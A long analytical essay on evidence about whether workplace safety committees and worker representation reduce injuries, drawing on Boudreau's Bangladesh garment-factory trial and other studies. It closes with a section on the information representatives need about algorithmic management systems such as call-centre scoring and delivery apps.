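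Union members might also be better at recognising that an injury or illness came from their work. If so, the gap should narrow for injuries that anyone would notice, but Donado found no such pattern. The gap was 70 per cent for injuries that led to at least five days off work and 47 per cent for those that led to at least 60 days off. But members may find it easier to take time off for the same injury, so days lost are an imperfect measure of severity.

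More dangerous work explains some of the difference. In 1988 the survey asked people how dangerous or unhealthy their jobs were, and adjusting for their answers reduced that year's gap by around 45 per cent. The evidence was also weaker among people who stayed with the same employer, and no longer statistically significant when Donado looked at blue-collar workers alone. One possible reason is that people leave the union when they move from the shop floor into management, where they would have fewer injuries anyway.

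Donado also considered whether workers take more risks when a union has made them feel safer. The results are consistent with this but do not establish it. Donado concludes overall that unions' effect on nonfatal injuries is insignificant at best. This is evidence against a large benefit from union membership, but it is only weak evidence about safety committees or representatives, because the survey did not record whether workers had either.

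### Why severe injuries are a better measure

A modest increase in reporting can hide a real improvement in safety, which is the problem Boudreau raised. If a committee reduces injuries by 20 per cent but the fraction that workers report rises by 25 per cent, the number of recorded injuries stays the same.

Workers and employers can leave a bruise off the record more easily than an amputation. In an invented example, a committee prevents a fifth of all injuries, and workers go from reporting half of their minor injuries to reporting three-quarters. They report every severe injury both before and after the committee is set up.

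| | Minor injuries that happen | Minor injuries recorded | Severe injuries, all recorded | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the committee | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| After the committee | 80 | 60 | 8 | 68 |

The recorded total rises by 13 per cent even though the factory has become safer. The count of severe injuries falls by 20 per cent, which matches the true fall in injuries.

Studies of deaths at work are more favourable to unions. Of the 11 estimates for fatal injuries in Donado's review, four showed a statistically significant reduction and none a significant increase. Preventing deaths could add only slightly to the number of nonfatal injuries, if workers survived accidents that would otherwise have killed them. The United States had about 850 nonfatal injuries for every death, so turning even 40 per cent of deaths into nonfatal injuries would raise the nonfatal total by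 less than 0.1 per cent.

The pattern is similar in coal mining. *Hand in Hand* (Stoller, 2015) reports that Morantz's later study of American mines linked unions with 13–30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 28–83 per cent fewer deaths. Non-traumatic injuries, which are presumably easier to leave unreported, were more common in the union mines.

The largest comparisons come from construction in Ontario. Benjamin Amick and colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, matched lists of unionised contractors to injury claims from 2006 to 2012, using data on about 45,000 firms and 1.5 million workers. Union firms had 23 per cent fewer claims involving time off work, or 14 per cent fewer after adjustment for firm size and other differences. But they had 28 per cent more claims without time off. Stoller quotes Amick as suggesting that union workers may be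 more likely to report minor injuries where managers are committed to safety.

Another explanation is that union firms more often gave injured workers light duties, which would turn lost-time claims into claims without lost time. The follow-up study makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* (2021), union firms had 25 per cent fewer lost-time claims between 2012 and 2018 and 16 per cent fewer critical or severe injuries. This time, claims without lost time did not differ significantly.

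The difference also depended on firm size. Lost-time claims were 44 per cent lower in union firms with at least 50 full-time workers, and about 25 per cent lower in those with 5 to 49. Among firms with fewer than five workers, unions made no apparent difference. Lynda Robson, who co-led the follow-up, suggests that very small firms may lack safety expertise or have less experienced workers, and notes that Ontario sets different safety requirements for them. The owner of a four-person firm may also hear about a loose scaffold without any formal channel.

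These results are among the most encouraging in the literature, but a body that represents the unionised part of the industry paid for both studies. The researchers also compared union firms with non-union firms, so they could not separate the effect of safety committees from that of union training or more experienced workers. Robson says the follow-up was not designed to explain the difference.

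Severe injuries are also rare, which makes them hard to study in small samples. A factory that averages ten a year could easily have seven or thirteen by chance, so a fall from ten to eight in one year is weak evidence that it has become safer. Even with 45,000 firms, Amick's team had too few critical injuries to adjust for firm size, and Robson's team could not analyse deaths. Counting only severe injuries also doesn't solve the problem that unions are attracted to dangerous workplaces, where severe injuries are presumably more common too.

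### Having a committee and running one well

Researchers can limit the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one always having been more dangerous than another, by comparing how much their injury rates change.

A study by the research institute RAND took this approach in Pennsylvania, where employers get a 5 per cent discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified joint safety committee. Injuries did not fall more at firms with certified committees than at other firms, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. Among the participating firms, however, injuries fell more at those that complied well with the requirements than at those that complied poorly.

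*Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees* (Morse, Bracker and colleagues, 2013) gives more detail on the Pennsylvania results. Training committee members and preparing an agenda were associated with lower injury rates, while a citation for failing to train members was associated with 1.79 more injuries per 100 workers. Perhaps committees prevent injuries only when they work properly, and some employers did the minimum to get the discount. But a firm that trains its committee and passes its audits is probably also better at maintaining its machines, so good management may explain the difference.

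Morse and colleagues studied how committees work in Connecticut, where the law requires one at every employer with 25 or more workers. They surveyed 380 committee members from 176 factories and compared the answers with compensation claims. The average committee had about nine members, who together spent 1,167 hours a year on committee work, at a cost of roughly $40,500. Since all the factories had committees, the survey could not show whether having one reduced injuries.

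Factories where the committee's chair considered ergonomics important had 2.34 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.61 in the other factories. Rates also tended to be lower where committees fixed problems quickly and planned safety training. They were slightly lower where committees had more shop-floor members, but the ratio of workers to managers made no difference.

Other results show that such associations can be misleading. Factories whose committees spent more time reviewing accident statistics had 3.89 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 2.72 at other factories. Factories that used the state's free safety consultants also had higher rates. This is probably because factories with many injuries have more statistics to review and more need of a consultant. Morse and colleagues also tested more than 90 characteristics and treated any result below the 10 per cent significance level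 as worth further analysis. They found about a dozen such results, but chance alone would produce about nine.

Their most interesting finding was that injury rates were higher in factories where managers and workers on the same committee disagreed more about how safe the workplace was. The correlation was 0.52 across the 49 factories where the two ratings could be compared, and the pattern held whether workers rated safety higher or lower than managers did. Managers who do not know what workers see might well set the wrong priorities, which would fit the argument that voice supplies missing information. However, almost all of the correlation came from nine unionised factories, and there was practically none in the 38 without a union.

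### What recent reviews can establish

Reviews of workplace safety research suggest that better evidence is scarce across the field. For the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), researchers at RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. They judged that only 18 met a high methodological standard and that the underlying studies were often poor. Many studies measured workers' knowledge of safety or attitudes to it, but not whether fewer people got hurt. In one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accident or injury rates.

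The interventions in those reviews included training, protective equipment and efforts to change safety culture, but the RAND Europe team did not list representatives or joint committees as a category. Their findings therefore justify caution about safety research in general, but do not show whether formal voice reduces injuries. One review found moderately strong evidence that legislation reduces injuries, although safety laws cover far more than the right to be represented.

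*Health and Safety Risks in Britain's Workplaces* (Bryson, 2016) avoided some of the problems with injury records by using managers' assessments of danger. In a survey of 2,680 British workplaces in 2011 and 2012, managers rated the risks their employees faced from 1 to 10. After adjustment for other differences, the ratings were lower where workers had representatives on site than where managers consulted employees directly. This is some support for representation over direct consultation, although the government's 1995 analysis had assumed that both would reduce injuries. But the ratings measure managers' perceptions of risk rather than injuries, and managers in safer workplaces may be more willing to deal with representatives.

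Bryson writes that clear evidence on which arrangements work best "remains elusive", partly because workplaces often adopt these arrangements in response to safety problems. Researchers could address this by assigning different arrangements at random, as they already do with school and employment programmes. Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh is a rare randomised study of safety committees.

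## When safety committees work: a randomised trial and the conditions found elsewhere

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. That July the government passed a law requiring a joint safety committee in every factory with 50 or more workers. Factory owners resisted the committees because they saw them as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, and enforcement remained weak even after that. Boudreau used this gap in enforcement to test the committees' effects.

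### What the trial randomised

Under the Bangladeshi rules, half of a committee's members are workers and half are managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, investigate accidents, and recommend improvements to the employer. The employer must train members and give them enough time for these duties during working hours.

The factories' customers pressed them to follow the rules. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was a group of 29 multinational buyers, including Walmart, Target and Gap, that had promised to enforce the law on their suppliers. A factory that did not comply with the Alliance's safety programmes could no longer supply any of these buyers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories over five and a half years.

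Before a factory could enter the trial, the Alliance checked that it had formed a safety committee and that its workers had chosen their representatives democratically, which often meant holding a new election. Boudreau then randomly assigned 41 factories to an enforcement programme and 43 to a comparison group that would join the programme after the study. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. In the first group, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days. It then approved each committee's plan for carrying out the legally required activities and monitored the committee for six months. Factories had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity, and repeated failures could lead to suspension.

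When the trial began, all but one of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper, so the trial randomised the enforcement of committees rather than their existence. But one committee in ten had never met, and only 15 per cent had ever assessed their factory's risks. In one factory in ten, at least one worker representative reported that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work. The results measure the effect of a powerful outsider making weak committees do their job. They may understate the difference between an active committee and none at all, because the comparison factories had committees too.

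### Small gains in safety

Boudreau's team visited each factory before the programme, about five months later, and nine or ten months after the first visit. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80.

Some of the results are in standard deviations, which measure how far individual results typically lie from their average. If factories pass an average of 20 items on a safety checklist, with a standard deviation of 3, an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations is about two-thirds of one item. Boudreau converted many separate measures into standard deviations and combined them into an index, so a rise of 0.22 in the index means roughly that the average measure improved by 0.22 standard deviations.

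| Short-run outcome | Effect of enforcement | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Yes |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations | Yes |
| Daily visits to the factory clinic (62 factories) | Down 15–16% | No (p about 0.07 to 0.10) |
| Injuries in the official register (66 factories) | Up 25% | No |
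| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | Down 0.14 standard deviations | No (p = 0.08) |
| Output per hour worked | Up 4–6% | No |
| Total wages | Down 1–2% | No |
| Number of employees | Down about 1% | No |

The gain of 0.22 in the compliance index is fairly large relative to the index's standard deviation, which was 0.26 among the comparison factories before the programme. An overall index varies less between factories than its separate parts do, because a factory that scores badly on one part often scores better on another. The gain of 0.16 in the safety index is more modest relative to its standard deviation of 0.41, and Boudreau describes the improvement in safety as small.

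Most of the rise in compliance came from committees carrying out more of their duties. By the second visit, 56 per cent of committees in the enforcement group had assessed the factory's risks, compared with 15 per cent in the comparison group. But in 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme by then, the committee had not assessed any risks, although the Alliance had recorded that it had. The research team concluded that a couple of these factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. An inspector who relies on documents can evidently mistake an assessment by managers alone for one that involved the committee.

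The gain in safety appeared mainly in an assessor's half-hour inspection of the production floor. Workers in the enforcement group were 9 to 18 per cent more likely to be using machines with proper guards and wearing the required protective equipment. The enforcement group did better on nearly all the checklist items, though only one difference was significant by itself. Better guards and gloves could plausibly prevent many injuries, since more than 60 per cent of the injuries in the factories' registers were to hands and fingers.

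The committees did not speed up repairs to the buildings. Boudreau points out that the remaining repairs often needed large investments, and that a quarter of the factories had already finished at least 90 per cent of their repairs. Still, committees seem to have had more success with cheap improvements than with expensive ones. In a warehouse where software directs the picking, a similar committee might get the pickers better gloves without changing the speed required of them.

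Boudreau found no detectable loss of productivity, wages or jobs. The productivity estimates in the table leave out a comparison factory that partly shut down for three months; including it would have made the programme look better. The estimates are imprecise, but they make a fall of more than about 3 per cent in output per hour unlikely. Exporting factories' prices did not change either.

Boudreau also checked whether people at factories in the programme had simply learned to give better answers. Boudreau's *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* (2024) compares what senior managers said about building repairs and worker-helpline calls with the Alliance's records. Managers in the enforcement group were no more likely to misstate the facts than those in the comparison group.

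### Why recorded injuries can rise as safety improves

Boudreau expected an active committee to encourage workers to report injuries, so used three measures of safety that depend on reporting to different degrees. Inspections depend on it least, because an assessor can see a missing machine guard whether or not anyone has complained about it. Clinic visits depend partly on workers' willingness to seek help, but factories do not use the visitor logs for official injury reports. The official injury register depends most on reporting, and also on how well managers follow the rules for keeping it. Since committees must investigate accidents, a more active one may add entries to the register even if workers behave as before.

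The results fit this expectation. Safety measured by inspection improved and clinic visits appeared to fall, while injuries recorded in the register rose slightly. Estimated minor injuries rose and major injuries fell, although either change could be due to chance. Workers in the enforcement group were also 75 per cent more likely to report a workplace accident to the research team.

If injuries truly fell by 15 per cent, as clinic visits did, the share of injuries entered in the register would have had to rise by 47 per cent to produce the 25 per cent increase in recorded injuries. That is possible because the registers probably missed many injuries. A comparison factory with 1,000 workers would have recorded about two injuries a month, while about 11 people visited its clinic every day, some of them with illnesses. Factories with better safety inspection scores had somewhat fewer clinic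 visits, but the scores were almost unrelated to recorded injury rates (a correlation of 0.02). The register alone would therefore have been a poor basis for judging the committees' effect on safety.

The trial could not measure the effect on deaths or severe injuries, because no worker died at any of the factories during the study and severe injuries were too rare to compare. Better guards and fewer clinic visits do not show whether a committee could prevent another building collapse.

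### What happened after the monitoring ended

The third visit took place three or four months after intensive monitoring had ended. The enforcement group was still 0.22 standard deviations ahead on compliance. Its lead on safety had fallen to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect had faded. The comparison factories had also improved by about 0.15 since the start. Their managers generally knew they would have to join the programme later, and 69 per cent of the factories in the trial belonged to companies with several plants, so good practice could have spread between the groups. Job satisfaction was now slightly higher in the enforcement group, but this difference could also be due to chance.

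Boudreau then examined how committees might improve safety and found the strongest evidence for the role of information. Committees in the enforcement group met about twice a quarter, compared with 1.3 times in the comparison group. Their minutes were about 22 per cent longer, with phrases such as "risk assessment" becoming more common and general ones such as "fire safety" less prominent. Workers also seemed to report more safety concerns, although this estimate is imprecise.

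There was little sign of greater cooperation or bargaining power. Workers did not think the committee had more authority over safety policy or responded better to their concerns. Worker representatives did not report participating more in meetings, so Boudreau suggested that managers may have done much of the extra talking. More information probably reached the people who could act on it, but the trial does not show how much came from workers and how much from managers who had to do a risk assessment for the first time.

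### Better-managed and worse-managed factories

Before the programme began, Boudreau asked managers how often they met with workers about production, and classed factories above the median as better managed and the rest as worse managed. This measures only one practice, but in an international survey, clothing firms that do well on it also tend to score well on management overall.

| Short-run effect, in standard deviations | Better-managed factories | Worse-managed factories |
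|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Physical safety and safety awareness | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Workers' rating of the committee | +0.39 | +0.02 |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The same enforcement strengthened committees in better-managed factories and had no clear effect on them in badly managed ones. The difference in compliance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). The difference in safety is less certain (p = 0.18), so the trial does not rule out that committees can improve safety in badly managed factories. Boudreau also did not assign good management at random, and better-managed factories may differ from the others in ways that the trial did not measure.

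The fall in job satisfaction is harder to explain. Boudreau suggests that workers in the worse-managed factories may have learned from the new committee that their employer would not or could not deal with them in good faith. These workers also became somewhat less willing to report accidents to the committee. By the last visit their job satisfaction was no lower than in similar comparison factories, while in the better-managed factories it had risen by 0.24. If Boudreau's explanation is right, an organisation that sets up a consultative body without being able to use it may briefly leave people less satisfied than before.

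### Conditions for an effective committee

Other researchers had already concluded that having a committee is not enough. Ostry and Yassi describe a study by Tuohy and Simard of workplaces in Quebec and Ontario. Injury rates were lower where committees had equal numbers of union and management representatives, and committees worked better when their members had more training and information. In a later review, O'Grady concluded that members' training was the critical factor.

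A team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) then searched for the conditions that recur across countries and industries. Its realist review, a method for identifying which mechanisms produce which results in which settings, found 31 relevant studies. UBC's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review* lists adequate information and training, a suitable mix of members, commitment from senior managers, and a clear mandate with a broad scope and matching powers, which may need to come from legislation. The studies contained little evidence on how to put these conditions into practice. They did not establish, for example, how many days of training are enough. *The everyday functioning of joint health and safety committees in unionized workplaces* offers one reason for such gaps: most research has focused on injury rates and compensation claims, so researchers know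 little about what committees do from day to day.

The Cardiff University study for Britain's safety regulator has a fuller list. Walters and colleagues drew six conditions from earlier research.

- The law clearly requires employers to involve workers.
- Outside inspectors enforce that requirement.
- Senior managers are committed to safety and to worker participation, and are able to support both.
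- The employer assesses and controls risks competently.
- Workers have independent representatives on site, with support from a trade union outside.
- Representatives consult the people they represent.

The Cardiff team then studied ten firms, five in chemicals and five in construction. The chemical firms that managed safety systematically also had the most developed consultation and better accident records than the industry average. Those with patchy safety management had poor consultation and worse records. Most of the ten firms lacked several of the six conditions, although the team thought it had chosen some of the better workplaces in each industry.

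Ten firms are too few to show which conditions matter most, or whether consultation itself reduced accidents. Several conditions on the list, such as competent control of risks, would probably prevent injuries even in a workplace with no representatives. The list is more useful for explaining how a committee that meets every legal requirement can still fail.

### Time and training

Safety representatives can't inspect a production line if they can't leave their work on it, so the right to time off is worth much less if their employer doesn't arrange cover. Managers at the chemical firms rarely refused time off, but they often organised work in a way that made it hard to take. One firm dealt with this by paying representatives overtime when a committee meeting fell outside their shift. *Participation in safety and health in European workplaces* (Walters and Wadsworth, 2020), a study of 143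 workplaces in seven countries, includes an interview with a safety representative at a small Swedish software company, who said that whenever the representative stepped away from work, "someone else will suffer for it".

The evidence on training is less consistent than the lists of conditions imply. Tuohy and Simard found that trained committees worked better, but Boudreau found no evidence that the Alliance's training explained the gains in Bangladesh. Two days of training for four members may have been too little to have an effect. The content of training may also matter. Research cited by the Cardiff team found that representatives valued courses run by British unions because the courses approached safety from the worker's point of view. Many of the representatives whom Walters and Wadsworth interviewed had received only minimal training, often from their employer, and it dealt more with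 technical rules and safe behaviour than with how to represent colleagues.

### Inspection and independent backing

Outside enforcement has the strongest evidence of these conditions, because it is the only one that was assigned at random, in Boudreau's trial. Walters and colleagues found it largely missing in Britain, where regulators rarely, if ever, enforced the rules on representation and consultation. A government inspector with a heavy caseload may also have less influence than the buyers in Bangladesh, who could end a factory's contracts. Even the threat of losing contracts achieved little in the worse-managed factories.

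Independent backing gives representatives information and protection that do not depend on their employer. On one British construction site, the main contractor let the union's convenor work full time as safety representative for everyone on the site. Nearly half of the manual workers surveyed there said the convenor was the person most likely to get a safety problem resolved. At the sites without a union, workers said they would not become union representatives for fear of victimisation by present and future employers.

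In the European study, the most effective representatives did their own research. A safety steward at a British car company checked management's claims against material from the regulator and the unions, and took advice from a full-time union official. Representatives at a public transport company reminded difficult managers what the law required.

Researchers disagree about how far such backing can make up for unwilling managers. The Cardiff team thought representatives would find it extremely difficult to make progress without management's commitment. Walters and Wadsworth cite later research on Australian coal mines, where unions and employers were hostile to each other but the miners' representatives were still measurably effective. These representatives had strong union support inside and outside the mine, kept within their legal powers, and were respected by government inspectors. Managers'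 commitment may therefore be unnecessary where workers have enough power, although few workplaces are as strongly organised as these mines.

### When managers take over the representative's role

A committee can have trained members, regular meetings and friendly managers and still not give workers an independent voice. Walters and Wadsworth found this in many of the 143 workplaces they studied, where safety managers had drawn representatives into systems that management designed and controlled. Both managers and representatives described the representatives' role as "the eyes and ears of management".

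At one unionised British factory, the safety manager praised the union for its total support and said of its representatives, "They get our message across." The senior union steward agreed that the union wanted to raise the same issues as management. In many other workplaces, representatives monitored whether colleagues followed the safety rules. A worker hurt while breaking a rule to meet a target might well hesitate to tell such a representative, and the committee would then miss evidence of a problem with the target.

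Elsewhere, managers bypassed the representatives. Some preferred to speak to workers directly, and one Estonian factory manager thought a representative could add little because workers already provided all the necessary information. Employers can overestimate how much they consult workers directly. The Cardiff report cites a British survey from the late 1990s in which 93 per cent of employers thought they consulted employees directly about safety, but only 53 per cent of employees agreed. In other workplaces, representatives learned of decisions and accidents too late. A Dutch works council member said the council saw the risk assessment but contributed little to it, and a senior British representative complained that "everything has been cleared away" before representatives heard about an accident.

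Walters and Wadsworth interviewed managers, representatives and workers separately, which makes it harder for one side's account to dominate. They did not measure how common each pattern was across Europe or compare injury rates. Most of the workplaces had volunteered for an earlier safety survey, so Walters and Wadsworth expect the general situation to be worse. They also start from the view that workers and employers have conflicting interests in safety. A reader who shares the Robens committee's belief in shared interests could see the British factory as a success.

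Boudreau's results partly support that reader. Safety improved in Bangladesh without any clear increase in workers' bargaining power, and most of the improvement came in factories where managers already talked to workers regularly. A representative who only passes information to management can still report a missing machine guard, and a manager who wants to fix it will do so. The arrangement is much less useful when the manager already knows about the hazard and profits from it, as may be true of a high picking speed.

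Scandinavian researchers describe a related problem, which the Cardiff report calls the "side-car effect". The reforms of the 1970s gave Scandinavian workplaces extensive joint safety bodies, which operated alongside the managers who decided on production and quality but had little influence on them. Managers passed safety problems to these bodies without giving them the money or authority to solve them. Strained backs and stress often result from staffing levels and the pace of work, which safety bodies do not decide. A warehouse safety committee would have the same difficulty if a software company or a distant head office set the picking algorithm's target.

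### Seats on company boards

One response to this difficulty is to give workers seats where the company makes its main decisions. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and monitors the company's executives. Workers elect a third of the board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger companies, but there the shareholders have the casting vote.

A change in German law allowed researchers to test the effect of these seats. Stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats if they were founded after 10 August 1994, but those founded earlier still did. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change, and found no effect on wages. A later overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), reports that the data rule out wage gains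 of more than about 4 per cent. Investment did not fall, although some economists had predicted it would.

Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, but left each company and its workforce to negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or in the management group. Boudreau, citing the German study and an early version of the Finnish one, describes the effects of board representation as very limited. The later Finnish results are somewhat more favourable. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, estimate that the law raised output per worker by about 7 per cent and, during a severe recession, reduced the number of people who lost their jobs without going straight into another by about 14 per cent. Workers did not become significantly less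 likely to leave for another employer, and the law had no effect on how often they were off sick.

These studies found no effect on sickness, which is their closest result on safety, but sick leave has many causes other than hazards at work. They therefore do not show that a safety committee works better than a seat on the board. They do suggest that such a seat changes less than both its supporters and its opponents expect. Jäger and Schoefer give three possible reasons: worker representatives are nearly always in a minority and can be outvoted, many European workplaces already involve workers informally, and industry-wide bargaining and labour law may already deal with the problems representatives would raise.

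Like the Bangladeshi committees, the Finnish arrangement mainly gave workers and managers a way to exchange information. Harju and colleagues interviewed Finnish representatives, who saw their role as improving communication and did not believe they had direct power over decisions. Most of the larger Finnish companies already had shop-floor representatives before 1991, whereas many of the Bangladeshi committees had hardly begun to meet when the trial started. A new right to be heard probably has more effect where workers had little voice before. But when Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller companies in 2008, the effects were again limited, even though the new representatives were much closer to the daily work than a board member would be.

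## What representatives need to know about an AI system

Exchanging information seems to have helped in Bangladesh and Finland, and it could matter even more with an AI system, because neither side can learn what the other knows by walking around the workplace. With AI, each side usually knows facts relevant to a decision that the other does not, which economists call information asymmetry. Affected people know what the system does to their working day, their pay or their loan application, while developers and deployers know its target, data and thresholds.

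*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how the delivery company Deliveroo used a system in Italy that cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A court in Bologna ruled this unlawful in 2020. The couriers knew why they had missed work but could not see how the system counted their absences. The company could see the rule, but a record that shows only an absence does not give the reason for it. Someone needs to know both the rule and the reasons for absences to recognise that the rule punishes people for being ill.

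### Harm that appears only across many cases

A scoring rule can do harm without any single score looking suspicious. That makes the harm harder for one person to detect and demonstrate than a hazard like a blocked fire exit, which they can photograph and ask a manager to clear.

Suppose software scores 50 calls a month for each worker in a call centre. It wrongly marks down 6 per cent of most workers' calls, but 12 per cent for workers with a particular accent. Workers with the accent can expect six wrong scores a month, compared with three for their colleagues. But about 8 per cent of the colleagues will get six or more by chance, so one worker's record proves little. If 40 workers with the accent combine their records, they will have about 240 wrong scores in 2,000 calls. At their colleagues' rate they would have about 120, and chance alone would rarely add more than about 20. To make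 this comparison, somebody would have to listen to the calls again and decide which scores were wrong.

*Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes a harder problem for freelancers on online marketplaces. A freelancer may gradually stop receiving invitations from clients because demand has fallen, because clients want something else, because the freelancer has edited their profile or because the platform has lowered their ranking. These causes look the same to the freelancer, and there may be no single decision to contest. Only the platform has the records needed to tell which cause is responsible.

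Workers can find out some of this by pooling their experiences. Simet and Bacciarelli report a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. People who had lost an account may have been more likely to respond, so the true proportion deactivated could be lower. The survey also could not show which rule or threshold had caused the mistakes, which a representative would need to know to propose a better one.

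### The records behind an objective

In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, the campaign group Privacy International asks employers to keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. Each entry would explain the algorithm's purpose, what data it uses, where the data come from and how much each input matters. It would also describe the authority and training of human reviewers.

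Such a register would describe the system as designed. To challenge the objective, a representative would also need records of how the system behaves in use. The examples in this table are invented.

| Information | What a representative could learn from it | Example from a call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Which harms or benefits it leaves out | The score rewards short calls, even if the customer has to ring again |
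| Inputs and weights | Whether something irrelevant affects the result | Tone of voice makes up a fifth of the score |
| Thresholds | Where the consequences begin | Workers who average below 70 lose their bonus |
| Error rates by group | Whether the same people bear most of the mistakes | Wrong scores are twice as common for one accent |
| Change log | Whether an update explains a sudden change | Scores fell in the week after a new version |
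| Incident records | Which harms the target does not count | Successful appeals and stress-related absence are rising |

A change log is most useful alongside other records. Wang suggests linking changes in a worker's ranking to dates, job categories and the work available at the time, so reviewers can compare similar periods before they suspect the algorithm. Incident records, like the injury registers in Bangladesh, omit anything that goes unreported.

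Representatives need these records even when workers receive explanations of individual decisions. If a manager tells a worker that a call scored badly because of long silences, the worker can dispute how long the silences were. But the worker needs more information to argue that silences should not count at all, for instance because workers who look up the right answer leave more of them. The manager may correct hundreds of scores without reconsidering the rule that produced them.

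### A works council and a delivery app

German works councils have some of the strongest legal rights to this kind of information. *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector* (Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo, 2024) examines how one council used these rights at a large food-delivery company in 2022 and 2023. The company's app assigned orders to couriers, planned their routes and continuously recorded their location and speed.

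The council wanted a say in how often the app recorded a courier's location. Less frequent tracking might improve privacy, but the council members did not know whether it would also lead the app to send couriers worse orders. They said that management would not tell them. One member said "I'm poking around in the dark" about the council's rights in general.

The council called in an outside expert, went to the labour court and pressed the company for documents. Council members and couriers also tried to figure out how the app worked, in part by writing their own programs. They still lacked the parameters they needed to predict what a change would do. Wotschack and colleagues attribute this partly to the technology and partly to "social opacity", meaning that management, in the council's view, was unwilling to share what it knew.

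Access to the code might not have settled the question about tracking, because the effect also depends on the restaurants, the traffic and the other couriers. The company could have found out by tracking some couriers less often for a few weeks and comparing their orders with everyone else's. A right to see existing documents does not help representatives much when the answer requires a new test.

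The researchers found no evidence that the company used the app to profile and discipline individual couriers, although they had expected to. The company required no more than two deliveries an hour and limited the distance of each order. The council suspected that managers used the data informally in appraisals, which the researchers could not rule out. One courier feared being given unattractive orders for making mistakes or being "rebellious", and had the impression that some colleagues were reluctant to criticise the company. Secrecy may therefore discourage complaints even where no rule penalises couriers for them.

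Couriers talked a lot about faults they could see, such as poor navigation and miscalculated arrival times. Pay, bicycles and the distribution of shifts caused more conflict than the algorithm did. The council also used its right to withhold consent to software changes as leverage for unrelated demands, which gave management a reason to be guarded. These findings come from 14 interviews with 11 people at one company where relations were already hostile, so other councils may get much better answers.

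Wotschack and colleagues review research on German manufacturing and logistics, including earlier work by Martin Krzywdzinski and colleagues. It suggests that software that guides workers through assembly or picking has caused few conflicts in these industries, partly because works councils secured data protection and prevented the monitoring of individual performance. Workers tended to accept devices such as smart wearables if they kept control of the data and the device made their work easier. These industries have stronger unions and a longer tradition of co-determination than food delivery, so the workplace probably explains the difference as much as the software does.

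### Call scores without visible criteria

Workers in British call centres know that software is judging them but not how. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of the workers said their employer constantly recorded their voice. Sentiment analysis software typically processes the recordings to estimate the speaker's mood or attitude.

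Supervisors used to judge workers on a small sample of calls, so one bad afternoon could distort the result. Software can score every call, which should give a fairer average and make recurring problems easier to find. But the employer can then compare thousands of scores, while each worker sees only their own.

Some workers' scores dropped after the software arrived, and nobody explained why. Managers and the outside suppliers typically said the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives suspected that tone and accent also affected the scores, and that the software might disadvantage neurodivergent colleagues. Representatives said the scores could affect variable pay by up to 40 per cent.

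Pannini and Benassi do not show that the software was biased. Scores could also have dropped because the old samples had made performance look better than it was, or because the new system measured different things. Error rates by group and a record of what changed would help distinguish these explanations. Without this information, the representatives could not tell whether to ask for a different target, better software or a clearer account of the existing rules. Workers seemed less hostile to the tools where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

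More detailed scoring is not necessarily easier to understand. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British legal firm, uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria. A worker given the full list would still need the weights to know which criteria mattered.

### When the employer does not know either

Representatives normally ask the employer about an AI system first, but the employer may not know the answer. Pannini and Benassi found that many call-centre managers appeared to understand little about how the algorithms worked. The problem is probably not limited to call centres. In a survey of 6,047 managers published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025, 27 per cent said they could not easily follow the logic of their algorithmic management tools. Some of the others may not have understood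 the tools well either, since a manager can find a dashboard easy to follow without knowing how the software calculates its figures.

One possible reason is that vendors withhold the details from their own customers. Neither the interviews nor the survey establishes this, because the managers may never have asked. Employers have an incentive not to ask if their duty to inform workers covers only what they already know. Under the British regulations of 1977, for example, a warehouse operator that bought a picking system without learning its target would have little information to hand over.

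An employer has the most leverage over an AI vendor before signing the contract. At that point it could require the vendor to supply error rates and notice of updates, and to let workers' representatives see both. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) proposes that the law hold employers responsible for the software they buy and vendors accountable for its flaws. An employer liable for a system's effects would have more reason to find out how it works.

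### Who has a right to information and expert help

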